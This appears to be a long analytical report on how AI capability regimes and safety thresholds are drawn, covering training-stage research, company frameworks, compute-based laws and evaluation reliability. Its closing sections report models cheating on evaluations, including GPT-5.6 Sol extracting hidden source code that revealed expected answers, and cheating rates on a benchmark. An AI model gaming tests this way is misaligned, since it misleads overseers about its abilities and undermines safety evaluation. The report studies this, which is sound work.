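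A change that is hard to see in the loss may still show up in the text a model writes. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Noah Hong and Tao Hong trained a 3.6-million-parameter transformer to write Shakespeare one character at a time. They ran the training five times and counted real and invented words in the output. The average length of real words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters in an S-shaped curve. The number of distinct invented words peaked near step 250 and then fell sharply.

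They also split the output into windows of 21 words and counted the real words in each. Dividing the variance of these counts by their mean gives the index of dispersion, which is 1 for a Poisson distribution, the standard pattern for rare, independent events. They used KL divergence to measure how far the whole distribution was from a Poisson one. Hong and Hong report that both measures changed sharply between steps 230 and 250, while the loss curve stayed smooth. Early on, the index was near 1 for real words and lower for invented ones, and by the end this had reversed.

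Steady improvement could produce that reversal. Suppose each word is real with probability p, independently of the others. The number of real words in a window then has a mean of 21p and a variance of 21p(1 − p), so the index is 1 − p for real words and p for invented ones. As p rises from 5 to 95 per cent, the index for real words falls from 0.95 to 0.05, and the index for invented words rises from 0.05 to 0.95. Both dispersion and KL divergence respond to p, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. A steady rise in p doesn't explain the brief disturbance around step 250 or the jump in word length.

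The boundary is also less precise than it appears. Hong and Hong place step 350 within the transition as well, and growth in distinct real words speeds up between steps 250 and 400. They acknowledge that they tested only one small architecture and one collection of text, and that their measures may not correspond to changes inside the model.

Across these studies, indicators agree best when they respond to the same event, as the loss bump and the in-context learning score probably do. Even then, some of the agreement can come from the method, because Olsson and colleagues used the in-context learning score to choose the window they highlighted on the other graphs. In a fairer test, two groups would choose boundaries for the same training run, one using the local learning coefficient and the other using effective rank, before seeing each other's results.

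### From pre-training to fine-tuning

Training stages are much easier to date, because the developer decides when each one begins. Many developers add mid-training between pre-training and instruction tuning. This stage continues next-token prediction on a more selective mixture of data, often with more mathematics, code or long documents.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the LLM Journey from Cognition to Expression with Linear Representations*, followed two models from the Chinese company Baichuan, with 7 and 33 billion parameters. They tested each model in two ways on multiple-choice questions about science, common sense and reading. In one test, they found the direction along which the model's activations varied most and chose the answer from each option's position along it. In the other, the model had to output the answer.

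Accuracy from the activations started at about 25 per cent, no better than guessing, and rose during pre-training. It levelled off after about 1.5 trillion tokens for the smaller model and 2.4 trillion for the larger one. The 33-billion-parameter model's own answers were much less accurate until instruction tuning, which nearly closed the gap but hardly changed the accuracy from its activations. Reinforcement learning from human feedback made a smaller difference. Instruction tuning used 4 million tokens, or one for every 750,000 in pre-training.

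These results suggest that the pre-training boundary matters more for what a model encodes, and the instruction-tuning boundary for what it expresses. Some of the gap between the two measurements may come from the tests, because the researchers used different prompts for each. For the activations, they also reported the layer that scored best on the test questions, which inflates the result slightly. They suggest that the accuracy from the activations is a ceiling on the accuracy of the model's own answers. This held in their experiments, but a better way of reading the activations could raise the ceiling.

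### Base, chain-of-thought and reasoning models

*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) compares people and models in a game with four buttons. One button shows red 90 per cent of the time and the others show red half the time. The player presses one button per round for 2 to 15 rounds, then names the biased one. Up to three buttons may be unavailable in any round. Guessing succeeds 25 per cent of the time and the best possible strategy succeeds 68 per cent of the time. People succeeded about 61 per cent of the time.

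Guiomar and colleagues sorted the models into three groups. "Base" models had to answer with a single token. Chain-of-thought models wrote out some reasoning even though the instructions asked for one letter. Reasoning models were trained in extended reasoning, and most had an adjustable effort setting. Across 19 open models, a model's group explained 86 per cent of the variation in success, and size explained 9 per cent. The reported losses imply that DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B succeeded in about 53 per cent of games, while Llama 3.1 405B, which has about 50 times as many parameters, succeeded in about a third.

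The result is striking, but the groups differ in both training and test conditions. Many of the models without extended reasoning had been instruction-tuned, so the "base" label does not mean that a model has only been pre-trained. Test conditions can also change the results of a single model. GPT-5's reported losses imply that it won about 45 per cent of games at the low effort setting and 60 per cent at the high one, with the same training. To isolate the effect of training, a study would have to give every model the same room to write out its reasoning.

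The grouping also predicts some kinds of behaviour much better than others. Guiomar and colleagues fitted a model of each player's decisions, including how decisively it acted on the evidence and whether it gave too much weight to early or recent rounds. The grouping explained 59 per cent of the variation in decisiveness, while size explained 15 per cent. For the weighting of rounds, the grouping explained only 7 per cent and size 12 per cent.

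Extended reasoning mostly helped models draw conclusions from the evidence. It reduced the loss in success rate from bad conclusions by 10.9 percentage points, but the loss from poor choices of button by only 3.0. The generalisation that reasoning models are better therefore holds much more strongly for drawing conclusions than for choosing buttons. The study covers a single game with one set of odds, so it doesn't establish that the same grouping would predict performance in programming or biology.

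### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

If reinforcement learning gives models new abilities, the step where it begins would be a natural boundary. If it only makes existing abilities more reliable, the boundary is less important to anyone who can afford many attempts. Researchers usually study this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p, and its attempts are independent, then

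pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a test has two problems, A and B. Before reinforcement learning, a model solves A in 30 per cent of attempts and B in 2 per cent. Afterwards, it solves A in 90 per cent of attempts and never solves B.

| Attempts per problem | Average pass@k before | Average pass@k after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 10 | 58% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

The training nearly triples the score on one attempt, but reduces the range of problems that the model can ever solve.

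In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, with answers that a program could check. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the original models generally overtook them as the number of attempts grew. The original models also already gave a reasonable probability to the trained models' solutions. Yue and colleagues concluded that the methods they tested mostly made models more likely to use reasoning they already had, whereas fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions could add new reasoning. Melody Li and colleagues' finding fits this conclusion, since the models whose representations contracted during reinforcement learning also produced less varied text.

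One objection is that a model given many attempts can be right by luck. Answers in the AIME mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guesses at random has a 63 per cent chance of getting the right answer at least once in 1,000 attempts. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), Xumeng Wen and colleagues therefore counted an attempt as correct only if the reasoning was also sound. This requirement is the non-coincidence condition from Harding and Sharadin's account of capability. Applying it changed the result, because the model trained with reinforcement learning then kept its advantage on some mathematics tests even with many attempts.

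Another objection is that the training runs were too short or too narrow. In *ProRL*, Mingjie Liu and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks. The trained model solved some problems that the original model failed on every attempt. That is good evidence of a large change, although it can't show that the original model had no chance of solving them. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 77 per cent chance of failing 256 times in a row.

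Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue (2025) offer a plausible reconciliation in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They trained small models from scratch on artificial reasoning problems, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. Reinforcement learning extended what the models could solve, even when they were allowed 128 attempts at each problem, when the training problems were just beyond what they could already solve reliably. It also needed pre-training to have supplied some of the necessary ingredients. On this view, the start of reinforcement learning isn't a boundary in itself, because the effect of reinforcement learning depends on the earlier stages and on the choice of problems. It is uncertain whether this holds for frontier models, and Guiomar and colleagues' results don't settle it because they did not compare the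 same models before and after reinforcement learning.

How much the boundary matters in practice depends on whether someone can recognise a correct answer. In the example above, a programmer with an automatic test for the second problem could run the original model 100 times and have an 87 per cent chance of getting at least one working solution. A patient asking for medical advice has no such test, so a model that is right 2 per cent of the time is useless to them. A developer would be unwise to treat the original model as belonging to a safer regime if they are worried about an attacker who needs only one success and can recognise it.

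### Why stage names do not transfer

The names of training stages aren't enough to compare models from different companies, even if each stage had a definite meaning within one company. Yan and colleagues distinguish a pre-trained model from an instruction-tuned one, while Guiomar and colleagues include instruction-tuned models in a comparison whose lowest group is called "base". Developers can also include questions with answers, or worked reasoning from other models, in pre-training or mid-training, so one company's "base" model may behave like another's instruction-tuned model.

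The order of the steps varies too. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning directly after pre-training, with no instruction tuning, and trained its successor, R1, with alternating rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. DeepSeek made the 8-billion-parameter model in the button game by fine-tuning a Qwen model on reasoning text from a larger DeepSeek model. This smaller model reasons at length but didn't go through its own reinforcement learning for reasoning, so a definition based on behaviour would classify it differently from one based on the training pipeline.

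The name of a training stage also doesn't indicate how much training took place. A model given a thousand steps of reinforcement learning on arithmetic would get the same label as one given a million steps on computer security. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* accounts for this by describing a regime with relatively little reinforcement learning, but it doesn't specify how much would end that regime. Developers could report the computing power and types of task used at each stage, and researchers could then look for the amount of training at which, for example, models start to exploit flaws in their tests.

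Outsiders often cannot get that information. Baichuan never released the 33-billion-parameter model, so nobody else could repeat Yan and colleagues' measurements on it. Guiomar and colleagues had to limit their comparison of group and size to open models because other companies don't disclose their models' sizes. An evaluator could instead define the stage by its effects, such as how much better a model does on a fixed set of problems with 100 attempts than with one. Other evaluators could check this without knowing the model's history, but they would be measuring performance, and the result would depend on the problems they chose.

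## How do developers and laws draw the lines?

AI companies and legislators can't wait for researchers to agree on a definition. Before each release, a company has to decide which safeguards the new model needs, and legislators have to specify which companies a rule covers. Both use capability thresholds or substitutes for them. They can set a threshold wherever they think prudent, so it marks a regime only if something about the models also changes there.

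### Three companies, three wordings

The best-known company frameworks are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework sets two levels for each kind of danger. A model is High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open up new ones. Harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs hundreds of billions of dollars. Google DeepMind sets Critical Capability Levels, at which a model might pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) pairs each threshold with the company's own plans and with more demanding recommendations for the whole industry.

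All three companies have a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, so their wording is easy to compare:

| Framework | What crosses the threshold |
|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in pace and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason |
| OpenAI, Critical level (April 2025) | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
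| Google DeepMind (2025) | Models have helped to speed up AI development, and progress is substantially faster than in the past |

If AI tripled the pace of progress at a company, that company would be over Anthropic's line and under OpenAI's Critical line. Whether it was over Google DeepMind's line would depend on what "substantially" means. The three developers could therefore label the same company differently even if they agreed on the facts.

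### How a verbal threshold becomes a verdict

A threshold written in words can't be tested directly, so evaluators have to write tests that stand in for it, choose a pass mark, test the model, and then judge whether the result shows which side of the threshold the model is on.

Applying Anthropic's early policy required judgement. One of its tests for autonomy used tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. The policy also called for a sixfold margin of scale, so that Anthropic would have warning before a model became dangerous. In a 2024 review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic found that it had not designed the tests in one domain to establish that margin, and had relied on rough predictions instead. Some tests had also left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model write out its reasoning. Anthropic thought the resulting risk was minimal, but both problems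 make a finding that a model has not crossed a threshold less reliable.

This approach works best when models are well short of the line. A 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to keep using its lighter safeguards if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. According to TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026), Anthropic explained that several models had since approached critical levels, and no one could establish whether they had passed them. In biology, the available tests could neither rule out a high risk nor demonstrate one.

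In its current policy, Anthropic says it can't specify in great detail in advance which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Instead, it asks developers to make a strong argument for safety. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that this makes trust the central principle, particularly since Anthropic can change the policy at any time. That is a fair criticism of the policy as a public commitment. But with a fixed test, a company could go on reporting passes and fails after the test had stopped measuring the ability it was worried about.

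### OpenAI's precaution

If tests can't settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, the company has to decide how to treat it in the meantime. In February 2026, according to the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI treated that model as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, though it had not established that the model had crossed that threshold.

This is sensible if wrongly calling a model safe would be much worse than adding unnecessary safeguards. But it makes the High label depend on the quality of the evidence as well as the model's ability. Suppose two models have the same ability, and evaluators test the first thoroughly enough to rule out the High level but run only a few inconclusive tests on the second. The company would treat only the second as High. Anyone studying High models would then include some that got the label only because their tests were inconclusive.

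In August 2026, OpenAI said it lacked the evidence to rule out that GPT-6 Astra would reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. On 1 September, it classified Astra as its first model at that level.

The category's wording still leaves room for judgment. In the 2025 framework, a model with tools can reach Critical by finding and exploiting serious flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. A model can also reach it by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack from only a general goal. Evaluators have to decide how many systems count as "many", how well protected a "hardened" system must be, and which tools to supply. Two careful teams could decide differently, and one might rate a model High while the other rates it Critical.

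### Past one biological threshold but not the next

In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic judged that the model had crossed a threshold called CB-1 but not one called CB-2. A model crosses CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use known chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It crosses CB-2 if it can replace the scarce expertise that is currently the main barrier to developing new chemical or biological weapons. A well-funded team could then do with the model what would otherwise require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. The baseline for this comparison is a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so it doesn't shift as ordinary models improve.

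The two halves of the verdict need very different amounts of evidence. Anthropic already plans to maintain the protections that go with CB-1, so it loses little by counting another strong model as past that line. The claim that a model is not past CB-2 is harder to support, because failing to find an ability does not show that the model lacks it. Nobody should test the claim directly by letting a team try to develop such a weapon to see whether the model can replace the specialist. Evaluators therefore have to reason from safer substitutes, and experts must judge how closely each substitute resembles the real task.

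Anthropic has also moved its line. The higher threshold it added in March 2025 described abilities that could substantially improve the weapons development of moderately resourced state programmes. In May 2026, it revised its threshold for new weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". A model that makes a team of experts much faster but can't replace any of them could be over the March 2025 line and under the current one. The new wording may well describe the danger better, but a researcher comparing a 2025 verdict with a 2026 one would have to check whether any difference came from the model or from the threshold.

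### Has AI progress doubled in pace?

Like OpenAI's, Anthropic's threshold for automated research contains a clear number. It has two routes. The first is met by models that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second has several conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities improve.
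2. The new rate is double both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help.
3. It is plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
4. If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

The fourth condition gives a reason for the threshold. It implies that beyond this point, faster progress produces better AI researchers, which speed up progress further. If so, forecasts based on the earlier pace would fail past the threshold. But such a loop could begin at a factor of 1.5 or 3, and Anthropic offers no evidence that it begins at 2.

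Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. Anthropic's example is a baseline year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain in "effective" scale. Two such years give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so a year with an 81-fold gain is twice as fast. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress. In February 2026, Anthropic first worded this as compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one, which some readers took to be about productivity. Anthropic corrected this in April.

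The choice of baseline makes a large difference. On Epoch AI's index, the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Doubling the earlier rate would mean 16 points a year, which the later pace almost reaches, while doubling the later rate would mean 30. The right baseline depends on whether AI had already contributed significantly to the faster progress after April 2024.

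Verdicts on this threshold changed quickly during 2026. In February, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross an earlier version of it, but acknowledged that ruling this out required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". Its evidence included a survey of its own staff. METR (2026) reviewed the resulting risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and because people are known to answer such questions poorly.

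In August, Anthropic reported that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of two. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR saw the private version of that report and calculated that its own figures implied a factor of 1.97. In the example with the ninefold baseline, a factor of 1.97 gives a 76-fold gain in a year and a factor of two gives an 81-fold gain, and no measurement of AI progress is precise enough to distinguish them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) therefore calls it plausible that the models of 15 July had crossed the threshold, but agrees that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards "not crossed".

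METR also made a broader assessment, using about 11 weeks of access to internal data and interviews with staff, and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes the finding that benchmark progress in the past year matched that of October 2023 to October 2025. This comparison resembles the policy's test but isn't the same, because AI may already have been helping during those two earlier years.

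METR ruled out growth in training compute as the explanation and guessed that the main cause was AI itself. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR also gave two reasons why it might be overstating the change. The acceleration might apply only to tasks that a program or a language model can grade, not to messier work. Or Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress, which would make the latest figure look better.

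Anthropic then changed its verdict, as Zinner shows from documents the company filed before selling shares to the public. On 2 November, Anthropic said it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic says it doesn't consider that model to have met the threshold, but calls this assessment uncertain.

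These statements are compatible because the first is about a trend and the second is about a model. But a faster pace doesn't necessarily mean a new regime, as with the speed-up on Epoch AI's index, so this threshold doesn't sort models into regimes. The policy blurs the distinction between trend and model by calling a model "highly capable" if it crosses the threshold. After November, it is hard to say whether Anthropic has such a model. This matters because the label can trigger outside review, or a delay if the company has a clear lead.

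Allowing expectations to count is still reasonable, because benchmarks measure finished models, and by the time they show an acceleration, the research that caused it is over. But outsiders can't check the verdict. METR listed forecasts for future models among the material it couldn't communicate because of Anthropic's redactions. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster.

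*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way around this conflict. Independent auditors would get deep, secure access to confidential information and publish conclusions that others could rely on, as financial auditors do. This would help with evidence, but an auditor would still have to choose the baseline and decide how much of the speed-up came from AI. METR and Anthropic shared most of the data but could not settle those points.

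### What the frameworks leave unmeasured

Many other thresholds contain no number. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

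The most important finding about thresholds is that every company scored below 25 per cent on defining its risk tolerance, the greatest risk it is willing to accept. Stelling and colleagues want companies to state this tolerance as a probability and a severity, for example no more than one chance in 100,000 per year of an accident that kills 1,000 people. Each company would then work backwards to a test score that signals danger and a level of protection that keeps the remaining risk within the limit. Many of their thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition, numerical or otherwise.

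Unless a company states how much risk it will tolerate, outsiders can't tell whether its threshold is in the right place. Two companies might both set a threshold of 60 per cent on the same test, one because it had calculated the risk and the other because it expected its next model to score 55 and so stay below the threshold. Stelling and colleagues also note that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, so all of them could relax their standards together.

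Their scores are limited as evidence because they involve some subjective judgement and record whether a commitment exists, not whether it is any good. They also cover frameworks from 2025, before Anthropic's rewrite. Putting a number in a condition does not by itself remove the need for judgement, as the doubling test shows, so a measurable condition helps only if people also agree on how to measure it.

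### Legal definitions of an advanced model

Legislators need a definition that a company can apply to itself and a court can enforce. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* compares several, and nearly all of them use training compute:

| Law or proposal | Which models it covers |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", which the law presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
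| US Executive Order 14110 (2023, since revoked), interim definition | Models above 10²⁶ operations, or above 10²³ if trained mainly on biological sequences |
| California's SB 1047, version of May 2024 (vetoed) | Models above 10²⁶ operations, or likely to perform as well as a 2024 model of that size |
| California's SB 1047, final version (vetoed) | Models above 10²⁶ operations whose training cost more than $100 million |

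The EU law defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Exceeding the compute figure only creates a presumption that a model has them. The European Commission can also designate a model below that figure, after considering criteria such as its parameters, training data, benchmark results and number of users.

If a definition refers to the most advanced models, its threshold rises as they improve. Brundage and colleagues, for example, define "frontier" as no more than a year behind the state of the art. If the best models gain 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, a model that scores 150 is at the frontier when the best model scores 160, but not once the best score reaches 165. This definition suits a regulator who wants to watch the newest models, but it is a poor boundary for a capability regime because a model that has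 left the frontier can still do everything it could do before.

Revisions to California's SB 1047 would have made it more likely to miss capable models as training became cheaper. The May 2024 version allowed for better algorithms by covering any model as good as a 2024 model trained at the compute threshold, even if it needed much less compute. The final version dropped this provision and added a minimum training cost of $100 million. At first, the minimum would have changed nothing, because training above 10²⁶ operations cost more than that anyway. But if the price of computing had later halved, a model that cost $150 million to train would have cost $75 million and fallen outside the law, even though its abilities were the same.

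California's SB 53, which did become law, also defines a frontier model by 10²⁶ operations, and includes the compute from later fine-tuning. Its strictest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, is similar, and Illinois's SB 315 also has a revenue test. Revenue is a reasonable guide to which companies can afford to write safety plans and hire auditors, but it doesn't measure what a model can do. A start-up with $490 million in revenue could train the same model as a company with $510 million, but would have fewer duties until its revenue grew.

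SB 53 also gives the companies' own thresholds a role in law by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework. Stelling and colleagues report fines of up to $1 million for each violation of the framework, but say it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A court might therefore have to decide what "significantly help" means in a document that the company wrote and can revise.

### Does training compute predict ability?

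Compute appeals to legislators because developers can estimate it before training starts and inspectors can check it afterwards from records. Capability tests can't be run before training, since there is no model to test. But compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and either relationship can weaken.

Training a model with 110 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations, by the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. Training one with 112 billion parameters on the same number of tokens takes just over 10²⁵. The EU's presumption covers only the second model, though nobody would expect a noticeable difference between the two. Such a line can still be useful if models far above it are usually much more capable than models far below it.

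Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, tested how well pre-training compute predicts what a model can achieve after post-training. They used about 5,000 existing results and tested more than 2,000 further models on six benchmarks. For each level of compute C, they estimated the score that 98 per cent of models do not exceed, using the formula

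attainable score = y₀ + Lσ(a + β log₁₀ C),

where σ is the S-shaped curve from item response theory. The score starts near y₀, rises with compute and levels off at y₀ + L. They call this curve a capability boundary, but it is a ceiling on scores at each level of compute and doesn't divide one group of models from another.

At 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's figure, the attainable score was 83 per cent on following instructions, 54 per cent on difficult mathematics problems and 42 per cent on graduate-level science questions. Including compute improved the predictions. When Zhang and colleagues fitted the curve to one period's models and applied it to the next, the share of models under the curve missed its target by 2.2 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute.

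These results don't support a natural boundary at any particular amount of compute. A more flexible curve, which could bend where the simple one couldn't, was no better at predicting later models. This is only weak evidence against a bend, because both curves were smooth and could only rise.

The method's curve also shows the best that developers usually achieve with a given amount of compute, not what a particular model does. Base models scored close to the curve on tests of knowledge but well below it on mathematics and following instructions, where post-training made a large difference. Some base models scored lower than others trained with less compute. By design, about 2 per cent of models scored above the curve, and a regulator worried about dangerous abilities would be especially interested in those.

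A fixed legal compute threshold works only if the relationship between compute and ability stays stable. On four of the six benchmarks it barely changed from one period to the next, but most of these periods were only three months long, and a law may stand for years. In mathematics, the highest ability reached with a given amount of compute kept rising. A model trained in 2026 could therefore fall below the threshold yet match the mathematical ability of an older model above it. Legislators would have to keep lowering the threshold to cover models of that ability, and the right reduction for mathematics would be too large for the tests of knowledge.

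## Why can one model fall into different regimes when it is measured twice?

Any legal or voluntary threshold relies on evaluators getting roughly the same result when they measure the same model twice. But when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the ARC Prize foundation published two scores for Astra on its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark that same day, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent. If a regulator had set a threshold of 80 per cent, one score would have put Astra below it and the other above it.

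### The same model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to work out the goal and rules by making moves, and the score compares the player's number of moves with the number people needed.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* attributes the gap to the harness. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the earlier part of long conversations (compaction). ARC Prize treats the Standard figure, 62.7 per cent, as the one that allows comparison between companies.

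| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

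The reasoning effort setting affects scores greatly in the Standard harness but barely in the Provider Adapter harness. Even with no reasoning effort, Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter harness than at maximum effort in the Standard one.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports how the test harness affected the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record of play passed 175,000 characters. When researchers retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI had an obvious interest in this result, but ARC Prize's own runs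 of Astra point the same way.

The Standard score is better for comparing companies' models under equal conditions, but the higher score is more relevant for deciding on safeguards, because any developer can use the same features through OpenAI's API. The higher score is also the relevant one under Harding and Sharadin's conditional analysis, which requires only one suitable set of background conditions.

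It is easy to compare scores from different harnesses by mistake. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet's own launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison uses Astra's score of 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large improvement. OpenAI also quotes ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt as saying that Astra effectively reached human parity on the benchmark. He was referring to Astra's use of fewer moves than the median person on 96 per cent of levels in the Provider Adapter harness.

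A better harness can also erase a gap between models. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, but according to TNW, Nvidia built a harness in which it cleared every level. This doesn't prove that Opus 5 can match Astra's best score, because it may have cleared the levels inefficiently. But an evaluator who had put the two models in different regimes because one scored 30 and the other 63 would have to reconsider.

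The effect also occurs outside games. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes an experiment in which Astra controlled robotic arms that had to stand three bottles upright. New control software let Astra adjust the arms' speed and send several commands at once. Its successes then rose from 5 out of 10 attempts to 10 out of 10, and its median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. Ten attempts is a small sample, but chance alone would produce a gap this large in success rate only about three times in a hundred.

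### Three ways to score cheating

Even with a fixed harness, evaluators have to decide what counts as success. METR (2026) faced this problem when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

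METR calculated the horizon under three rules:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The first estimate is roughly on par with Claude Opus 4.6's, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The last is nearly seven working weeks.

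The rule for scoring cheating can greatly change a model's measured horizon. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at 20-hour tasks. It solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. If cheating counts as failure, the model succeeds 30 per cent of the time, so its horizon is probably shorter than 20 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 80 per cent and the horizon is probably longer. If the attempts with cheating are discarded, the rate is three out of five, or 60 per cent, based on half the data.

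Each rule also has a drawback. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, but it may have cheated only because that was quicker. Counting it as success treats finding a loophole as the engineering work the task was meant to test. Discarding the attempts is closest to Harding and Sharadin's approach, because a model that looks up the answer isn't trying to do the task. But the discarded attempts were the only data METR had for several informative long tasks. This is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

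METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust. They depend on which attempts it detected as cheating and how it scored those attempts. The two higher estimates are also far above 16 hours, the longest time horizon METR trusts its tasks to measure. METR instead used OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

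The choice of rule can also change how models rank, because some cheat much more than others. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives the probability of cheating on CheatBench, a benchmark by the Center for AI Safety, as 11 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 39 per cent for Muse Spark 1.3 and 78 per cent for Grok. If the same pattern held on METR's tasks, a strict rule would lower Grok's measured horizon far more than Opus's. Instructions such as "Do your own work" sometimes reduce cheating, so a task's wording can also affect the horizon.

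### Faulty questions and uncertain human times

Sometimes the test is faulty. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark. These problems make up 27.6 per cent of the benchmark. At least 59.4 per cent of them, or about 82 problems, had test cases that reject correct solutions. That is about 16 per cent of the whole benchmark, even if every unaudited problem was sound.

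If those 82 problems rejected every correct solution, a perfect programmer would score 84 per cent. If a regulator set a cut-off at 85 per cent, no amount of programming skill would be enough to reach it. A model could still pass by reproducing memorised answers, and the audit found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems.

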